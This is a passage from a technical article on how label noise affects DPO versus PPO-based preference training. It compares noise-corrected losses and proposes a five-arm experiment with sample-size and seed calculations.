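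None of these corrections depends on where the score comes from. Replacing $\ell$ with the reward-model loss $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ leaves the cancellation unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues call the resulting pipelines cPPO and rPPO. Both apply the correction to the reward model and leave PPO unchanged.

### What correction does to the gap

Kong and colleagues applied these corrections to both forms of reward, using Llama2-7B and the Golden HH dataset. As in their uncorrected comparison, the PPO columns show scores for the reward model, not for a policy trained with PPO. The last two columns show results for ordinary losses on labels that PerpCorrect had repaired.

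| Flip rate | cDPO | cPPO | rDPO | rPPO | DPO, repaired labels | PPO, repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.04 | 96.18 | 96.65 | 95.92 | 97.51 | 96.38 |
| 20% | 90.85 | 93.63 | 95.22 | 93.73 | 96.24 | 94.04 |
| 30% | 83.23 | 90.62 | 93.90 | 92.05 | 95.53 | 93.99 |
| 40% | 65.60 | 88.02 | 90.45 | 90.62 | 94.92 | 93.17 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised the DPO score by 37 points and the reward model's by four, shrinking the difference between them from 33 points to 0.2. At lower flip rates, rDPO scored slightly higher than rPPO, but the standard deviations, which reached 5.3 points for rPPO at 40%, make those leads unreliable.

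The DPO scores are probably ranking accuracies. If so, an implicit reward can recover almost the same ranking from these labels as an explicit one, and the large difference without noise correction reflects how the ordinary loss trained the policy under those settings. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might also have reduced that difference. The explicit reward model still had a practical advantage because it did well without an estimate of the flip rate. Kong and colleagues' corrected methods relied on clean validation data for that estimate.

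cDPO and cPPO, which use label smoothing, still differed by 22 points when 40% of labels were flipped. Repairing the labels with PerpCorrect put DPO ahead at every flip rate, by 1.1 to 2.2 points. PerpCorrect trains a copy of the policy's starting model with DPO on the clean pairs, then reverses labels where the copy assigns an unusually low probability to the response marked as preferred. This method may suit DPO particularly well, and it doubled the running time.

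The correction was less reliable elsewhere. With the smaller phi-2 model on Golden HH, rDPO reached 84.6% at 40% flips, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. On OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, rDPO was worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate and fell to 45.2% at 40% flips. Kong and colleagues did not train an explicit reward model on OASST1, so it is unclear whether rPPO would also have failed there.

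Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment is more useful for judging PPO, because a gold judge scored the text each policy generated. Ordinary DPO and ordinary PPO both scored 0.99 when trained on clean labels. The other losses reduce to the ordinary ones when the assumed flip rate is zero, so 0.99 serves as the clean score in every row.

| Loss | DPO at 40% flips | PPO at 40% flips | Robustness gap |
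|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| Smoothed (cDPO, cPPO) | 0.83 | 0.87 | +0.04 |
| Corrected (rDPO, rPPO) | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.05 |

Whether PPO or DPO comes out ahead depends on the loss. Smoothing helped the reward model and hurt DPO, so an experimenter who applied it to both pipelines for fairness would have found PPO more robust. The full correction improved both and left DPO ahead. Chowdhury and colleagues knew the exact flip rate, so these results are a best case for rDPO and rPPO.

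rDPO also scored 0.99 at all five checkpoints, while ordinary DPO varied between 0.72 and 0.93. In this experiment at least, correcting the loss made the stopping time irrelevant for DPO. IPO and SLiC, which change the shape of the loss without using the flip rate, finished at 0.82 and 0.90.

The true flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% with rDPO. They chose 10% based on rDPO's accuracy on part of the test set and used the same rate for cDPO. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. cDPO might have done better with a rate chosen for it, and choosing the rate on test data could have slightly inflated rDPO's result.

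### Newer methods and reward models

Recent methods try to identify which labels are wrong instead of assuming one flip rate for all. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the responses, their probability under the model and how strongly the model prefers one. If the estimate exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the model trains towards the response labelled as the loser. This could correct a shared bias, which a uniform correction cannot do.

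Estimating such rates from labels requires further assumptions, however. If annotators prefer a response 80% of the time but 70% of their labels are flipped, it will be labelled as preferred 38% of the time. Clean labels from annotators who prefer it 38% of the time would give the same result. To estimate the rates, the method relies on what the model learns before it starts memorising errors, so the length of this initial stage is another setting to tune.

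*PLC-DPO* also starts with ordinary DPO, then uses the policy's own margins to correct labels. If the early policy has learned a mistake, the correction can reinforce it.

Noise correction did not always help on data without added flips, which is a reason not to apply it by default. After one epoch on UltraFeedback, with three models and seven benchmarks, cDPO beat ordinary DPO in only three of 21 comparisons, while PLC-DPO won 19. A method listed as rDPO won seven, but that row may not test the noise-corrected loss, because the paper cites Park and colleagues, whose similarly named R-DPO penalises length. The size of the gains also depended on the judge. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO's win rate on the Vicuna benchmark was 76.9% with the original judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

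Either method could work with an explicit reward. *When Human Preferences Flip* gives its loss for both reward models and DPO, but its experiments cover only offline methods. PLC-DPO takes its margins from the policy and is compared only with offline methods, although its formulas would work equally well with a reward model's margins. Zhang and colleagues, who filtered labels with two reward models, and Wang and colleagues, who developed noise-resistant losses, worked with both explicit reward models and DPO. Neither group directly compared a corrected PPO policy with a corrected DPO policy, so the small film-review experiment remains the clearest evidence on that comparison.

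## An experiment that separates the causes

Training one model with PPO and another with offline DPO on the same flipped labels measures the robustness gap but not its cause. Three intermediate methods, each sharing some features with PPO and others with offline DPO, can show how much of the gap comes from the reward model, from on-policy sampling and from PPO itself. The procedure has six steps:

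1. Choose a gold judge and have it label every training pair.
2. Flip a random share of the labels, at several rates including zero.
3. Train the reward models on the flipped pairs.
4. Train all five methods ("arms") from the same starting model, using the same flipped pairs and the same prompts.
5. Give each arm the same number of tuning trials at every flip rate.
6. Score every policy's responses to new prompts with the gold judge.

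### The judge, the pairs and the flips

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared alignment methods on Llama 3 models. As a gold judge, they used a much larger reward model, with 340 billion parameters, both to label the training data and to score the results. They chose settings on 1,024 prompts and tested on another 1,024, plus 805 from AlpacaEval. In a trial comparison of two training sets, the judge's scores distinguished the resulting models, while scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, varied too much to do so.

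Because this kind of gold judge is itself an explicit reward model, its preferences may be easier for another explicit reward model to learn than for an implicit reward. A second judge that works differently, such as a chat model that compares two responses, should therefore also score the final policies.

The source of the responses also matters. If the starting model wrote them, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, offline DPO already trains on nearly on-policy data, so fresh sampling adds less. To test a claim about ordinary preference datasets, it is better to keep the dataset's own responses and have the gold judge relabel them, as Tang and colleagues did.

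Each pair is assigned a random number between 0 and 1, and its label is flipped if the number is below ε. The same number is used at every rate, so a pair flipped at 10% stays flipped at 20%, and changes between rates don't depend on which pairs were chosen. Rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% cover the useful range. The experiment can be repeated with errors concentrated on close pairs. To reach a target error rate with this kind of noise, Gao and colleagues raised their noise setting in small steps until the share of wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 pairs reached the target.

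Tuning has to include the clean condition, because a poorly tuned clean run makes a method look robust to noise. Twelve trials per arm at each flip rate would cover a few learning rates, values of β and training lengths, with the best trial chosen on noisy validation pairs. The reward models need their own trials, as many for the implicit reward as for the explicit one.

### Five arms

| Arm | Training method | Responses | Source of the training signal |
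|---|---|---|---|
| A | Offline DPO | Fixed pairs | The flipped labels |
| B | Offline DPO | Fixed pairs | Labels from the explicit reward model |
| C | Online DPO | Fresh samples | Labels from a fixed implicit reward |
| D | Online DPO | Fresh samples | Labels from the explicit reward model |
| E | PPO | Fresh samples | Scores from the explicit reward model |

Arm C uses the implicit reward from a DPO model that is trained separately on the flipped pairs and then frozen, so that the policy never scores its own samples.

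Both rewards should start from the same network and score one response at a time. Tang and colleagues note that their preference model could process both responses together, which may have given it an advantage over the policies they used as classifiers.

Arms C and D should sample two responses per prompt and label that pair. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 and kept only the best and the worst. Arm B has no such selection, so using it in C and D would add another difference between B and D.

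Each comparison between arms changes as little as possible:

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| A with B | The explicit reward model replaces the flipped labels, on fixed responses |
| C with D | The explicit reward replaces the implicit one, on fresh responses |
| A with C | Fresh responses with implicit-reward labels replace the fixed pairs |
| B with D | Fresh responses replace fixed ones, with the explicit reward model in both |
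| D with E | PPO replaces the DPO loss |

The last comparison changes more than the optimiser. PPO also uses a value model and the size of each score, while online DPO uses only which response scored higher. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference to matter less as labels get noisier. They proved that, with a suitable way of sampling, online DPO closely follows the RLHF objective when reward differences are small and departs from it when they are large. In their experiments, RLHF had a clear advantage when the reward was multiplied by larger factors. Flipped labels make the learned rewards smaller, so PPO might lead online DPO on clean labels and lose part of that lead on noisy ones. PPO would then count as less robust to noise, even if it never scored below online DPO.

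All five arms use only the prompts in the preference pairs. They still differ in compute, which needs logging and, where possible, matching. Recording each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model also makes it possible to compare the arms at the same divergence.

### Relabelling only unseen pairs

Arm B understates the reward model's benefit if the model relabels the pairs it was trained on. Suppose 18,000 of 60,000 labels are wrong and the reward model has memorised half of them. Relabelling then returns at least 9,000 wrong labels, however well the model ranks new pairs, and label noise would hurt arm B almost as much as arm A. The missing benefit would look like an effect of on-policy sampling, because in arm D the same model scores new responses, for which it has no memorised label.

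The solution is to split the prompts into five groups and train five reward models, each on four of the groups. Each model then relabels the group it has not seen. Some datasets contain several pairs for one prompt, and splitting by prompt keeps those pairs in the same group. Each model trains on 80% of the labels, so training all five takes four times as much compute as training one model on all the labels.

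Arms D and E should use the same five reward models, with each prompt's responses scored by the model that wasn't trained on that prompt. A single reward model trained on all the labels would give D and E a better reward model than B's. The implicit rewards in arm C need the same five-way split. The Bradley–Terry loss determines only differences between scores, so the five models' scores may be centered at different levels. PPO requires correcting this by subtracting each model's average score on the starting model's responses.

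In their work on preference distillation, Zhang and colleagues relabelled the same pairs that their reward model had trained on. They also trained an explicit and an implicit reward on randomly flipped labels, using the same underlying network and optimisation settings. The implicit reward memorised the labels completely, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. This suggests that relabelling the reward model's training pairs may have done little harm.

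This is unusually direct evidence that the two forms differ in how readily they memorise errors, but it comes from one set of training conditions. An explicit reward model trained for longer, or at a higher learning rate, could well memorise labels too. Relabelling only unseen pairs avoids having to assume that the explicit reward model doesn't memorise labels.

### Dividing up an invented gap

Suppose that at a flip rate of 30% the five arms show these degradations, all of them invented:

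| Arm | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|
| A: offline DPO | 20 |
| B: offline DPO, relabelled pairs | 14 |
| C: online DPO, implicit reward | 16 |
| D: online DPO, explicit reward model | 8 |
| E: PPO | 7 |

The robustness gap between offline DPO and PPO is 13 points. There are two ways to get from one to the other:

| Change | Reward model added first | Sampling added first |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 6 (A to B) | 8 (C to D) |
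| On-policy sampling | 6 (B to D) | 4 (A to C) |
| PPO in place of online DPO | 1 (D to E) | 1 (D to E) |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

The reward model accounts for 46% of the gap if it is added before sampling and 62% if it is added after. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two changes interact. On its own, the reward model reduces degradation by 6 points and sampling reduces it by 4. Together they reduce it by 12, which is 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

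This interaction is plausible. Fresh responses differ from the training data, and implicit rewards have tended to rank such responses less accurately than explicit rewards have, so an explicit reward model can prevent more errors there. The same 2 points could also be counted as a benefit of sampling, which helps more when responses are scored more accurately. Averaging the two orders gives 7 points for the reward model, 5 for sampling and 1 for PPO. The average is a reasonable summary, but it is a convention, and reporting it alone would hide the interaction.

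The interaction can also be negative. If arm D had lost 12 points instead of 8, the two changes together would have saved 8 points, less than the 10-point sum of their separate savings. Both changes would then be preventing some of the same damage, and the reduction in that damage would be attributed to whichever change was added first.

### Controls for relabelling and dataset size

Comparing A with B measures what a PPO pipeline gains by putting a reward model between the labels and the policy. It does not show that the reward has to be explicit, because a held-out implicit reward could also correct some labels. Relabelling the fixed pairs with an implicit reward of this kind would be a useful sixth arm.

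Suppose this arm lost 17 points in the invented example. Then 3 of the 6 points between A and B would come from relabelling with any trained model, and the other 3 from the explicit form. In the comparison of A with C, fresh sampling would now account for only 1 of the 4 points, and relabelling for the other 3. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison of this type without added flips. They trained policies on soft labels from either an explicit or an implicit reward, and the explicit reward gave better results.

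A seventh arm can separate the effect of wrong labels from that of having less information. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 16% of the original information, so this arm trains offline DPO on a random 16% of the pairs, with clean labels. It should lose a similar amount of information but have no wrong labels to memorise. If this arm lost 12 points and arm A lost 20, the other 8 would come from the wrong labels.

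Running online DPO on the same small clean set would show whether the robustness gap is only a difference in data efficiency. Swamy and colleagues found no sign of such a difference when they shrank a summarisation dataset without flipping labels. Online DPO's lead over offline DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. If noise only reduced the amount of information, their result would imply a robustness gap close to zero between these two methods.

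They also identified a task that could serve as a negative control, which is writing two-word summaries. On this task, an added round of online DPO improved the offline policy by about one point at most. They attribute this to two-word summaries being about as easy to write as to judge. A large robustness gap on this task would suggest that something other than the ease of judging responses was protecting the policy from label noise.

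### Three of the arms in practice

Zhang and colleagues have already run an experiment close to arms A, B and D on flipped labels. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF, and used a seven-billion-parameter gold judge to provide the preferences and score the policies.

Their counterpart to arm B, called DP3O, trains on fixed responses with a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's estimated probabilities. Their counterpart to arm D is three rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt and trained on the pair that the reward model ranked furthest apart. These are win rates against the starting model, with the degradations calculated from them:

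| Method | Closest arm | Win rate at 0 / 30 / 45% flips | Degradation at 30% | Degradation at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A | 78.6 / 66.0 / 52.1 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| DP3O | B | 82.7 / 71.4 / 54.2 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | D | 84.3 / 67.2 / 16.8 | 17.1 | 67.5 |

Iterative DPO was the best method on clean labels and the least robust to label noise. At 30% flips it lost 4.4 points more than offline DPO, and at 45% it was far worse than the model it started from. At a 45% flip rate, the 4,700 training pairs, one per prompt, carry about as much information as 47 clean pairs. The reward model's ranking must have been close to arbitrary, and training on the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses pushed the policy strongly toward whatever the reward model happened to score highly. These results suggest that on-policy sampling made the damage from label noise worse.

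The benefit of the explicit reward model depended on the opponent. With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O's win rate against the starting model fell by 1.4 points less than DPO's. Against the dataset's preferred responses, a stronger opponent, DPO's win rate fell by 15.6 points and DP3O's by 5.5, a difference of 10.1. An experimenter who chose the opponent after seeing the results could therefore report either a small effect or a large one. Naming the opponent in advance prevents this, and also reporting the average gold score makes the result less dependent on any one opponent.

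The experiment did not include PPO or online DPO with an implicit reward. It also used the same training settings for almost every method and flip rate, so some of iterative DPO's decline may come from a β that was too low for a noisy reward model. Still, it is the closest published test of the design, and its results suggest that sampling is not a source of robustness.

### How many prompts

A win rate near 50% measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two degradations combines four win rates, so with independent samples its standard error is twice as large, about 3 points. A true gap of 5 points would often go undetected.

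Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance that one prompt per condition contributes. A single win or loss has a variance of at most 0.25, so four independent ones give $V = 1$. For a gap of 5 points, $n = 7.84/0.05^2$, or about 3,100 prompts per condition.

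Smaller effects require far more prompts. The 2-point interaction in the invented example combines eight win rates, so $V = 2$ and measuring it requires about 39,000 prompts. Measuring the 1-point difference between online DPO and PPO requires about 78,000. Few experiments could measure either effect, so a study of ordinary size should not claim to have found or excluded an interaction of about 2 points.

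Using the same prompts for every policy reduces the requirement. Some prompts are harder than others for all the policies, and subtracting one policy's score from another's cancels this shared difficulty. The opponent's response to each prompt should also stay the same. Miller also recommends sampling several answers per prompt to average out random variation between answers.

The size of the saving depends on the data. Suppose a policy's chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and the chances of any two policies have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes:

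| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each policy | 1 | 3,100 |
| Same for every policy | 1 | 2,600 |
| Different for each policy | 4 | 1,600 |
| Same for every policy | 4 | 1,000 |

Four responses to one prompt are not four independent observations, so the analysis should average them before calculating the standard error across prompts. Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half its true size, the experiment needs four times as many prompts as planned.

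The flip rate also affects the feasible sample size. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DPO lost 5 to 9 points with 20% of labels flipped and 16 to 19 points with 40% flipped. To produce a 5-point gap at 20%, PPO would have to avoid more than half of DPO's loss, and perhaps all of it. Unless PPO is that robust, the main comparison is more likely to detect a gap at 30% or 40%.

### Seeds and multiple comparisons

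More prompts cannot reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose each condition's win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds, less than the 3 points that He and colleagues observed for PPO on HH-RLHF. A gap based on one run per condition would then have a standard error of 4 points, even with unlimited prompts.

Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 1.8 points. With five seeds per condition, variation between seeds alone would produce that much error, before counting any from the choice of prompts. Under the assumptions already used, if all policies answer the same prompts once each, six seeds would require about 5,400 prompts, eight would require 2,100 and ten would require 1,500. With eight seeds, five arms and two flip rates, the experiment takes 80 training runs, plus those for tuning and for the reward models. Other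 flip rates can use fewer seeds if they are included only to show the shape of the curve.

Each seed should use a new random choice of flipped labels, shared by all the arms. The luck of which labels were flipped then affects every arm in that seed, so it partly cancels when the arms are compared. The simplest analysis is to calculate the gap for each seed and use the spread of those gaps to estimate the uncertainty. With only eight seeds, the multiplier should be 2.36 rather than the usual 1.96, so the numbers above are slightly optimistic.

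Testing several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this across every comparison made, not only those reported. One of its methods, Holm's correction, tests the smallest p-value against the strictest threshold. For six comparisons (the overall gap and the five between individual arms), that threshold is 0.0083 instead of 0.05. Meeting it raises the basic requirement from 3,100 prompts to about 4,800. Researchers can instead name one main comparison before training begins and treat the others as exploratory.

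Showing that two arms are equally robust requires an equivalence test, to check whether the difference lies within limits set in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough. With limits of ±5 points, independent samples and a true difference of zero, 80% power requires about 3,400 prompts, before allowing for variation between seeds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines such tests with a check in which two samples come from the same model, so any apparent difference must be an error. The same check here would split arm A's seeds into two groups and calculate the robustness gap between them. A result far from zero would mean that the standard errors are too small or the scoring is faulty.

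### Result patterns

In this table, "about equal" means an equivalence test succeeded, and "less" or "more" means a difference larger than its uncertainty. All patterns refer to degradation, so an arm that degrades less is more robust.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Relabelled DPO (B) loses less than offline DPO (A); B, D and E are about equal | The reward model accounts for the gap, without help from fresh samples or PPO |
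| B and A are about equal; both online DPO arms (C and D) lose less than A and are about equal | Training on fresh responses with a learned judge accounts for the gap, and the judge's reward need not be explicit |
| A, B and C are about equal; D loses less | The explicit reward model helps only when it scores fresh responses |
| B and C both lose less than A; D is about equal to both | The reward model and sampling prevent the same damage, so the credit depends on the order |
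| A and D are about equal; PPO (E) loses less | The cause lies in PPO, through its optimiser, its value model or its use of score sizes |
| D loses more than B | Fresh sampling amplifies the reward model's errors |
| E loses more than D | PPO exploits the noisy reward model more than online DPO does, or its settings suit clean labels better |
| The gap is about the same on flipped labels as on a small clean set with equal information | The arms differ in data efficiency, with no sign that wrong labels do extra harm |
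| All five arms are about equal | Any robustness gap at this flip rate is smaller than the limits set in advance |
| No difference is significant and the equivalence tests fail | The experiment was too small to support a conclusion |
| The pattern changes with the flip rate or the judge | Each conclusion holds only for the rate and judge that produced it |
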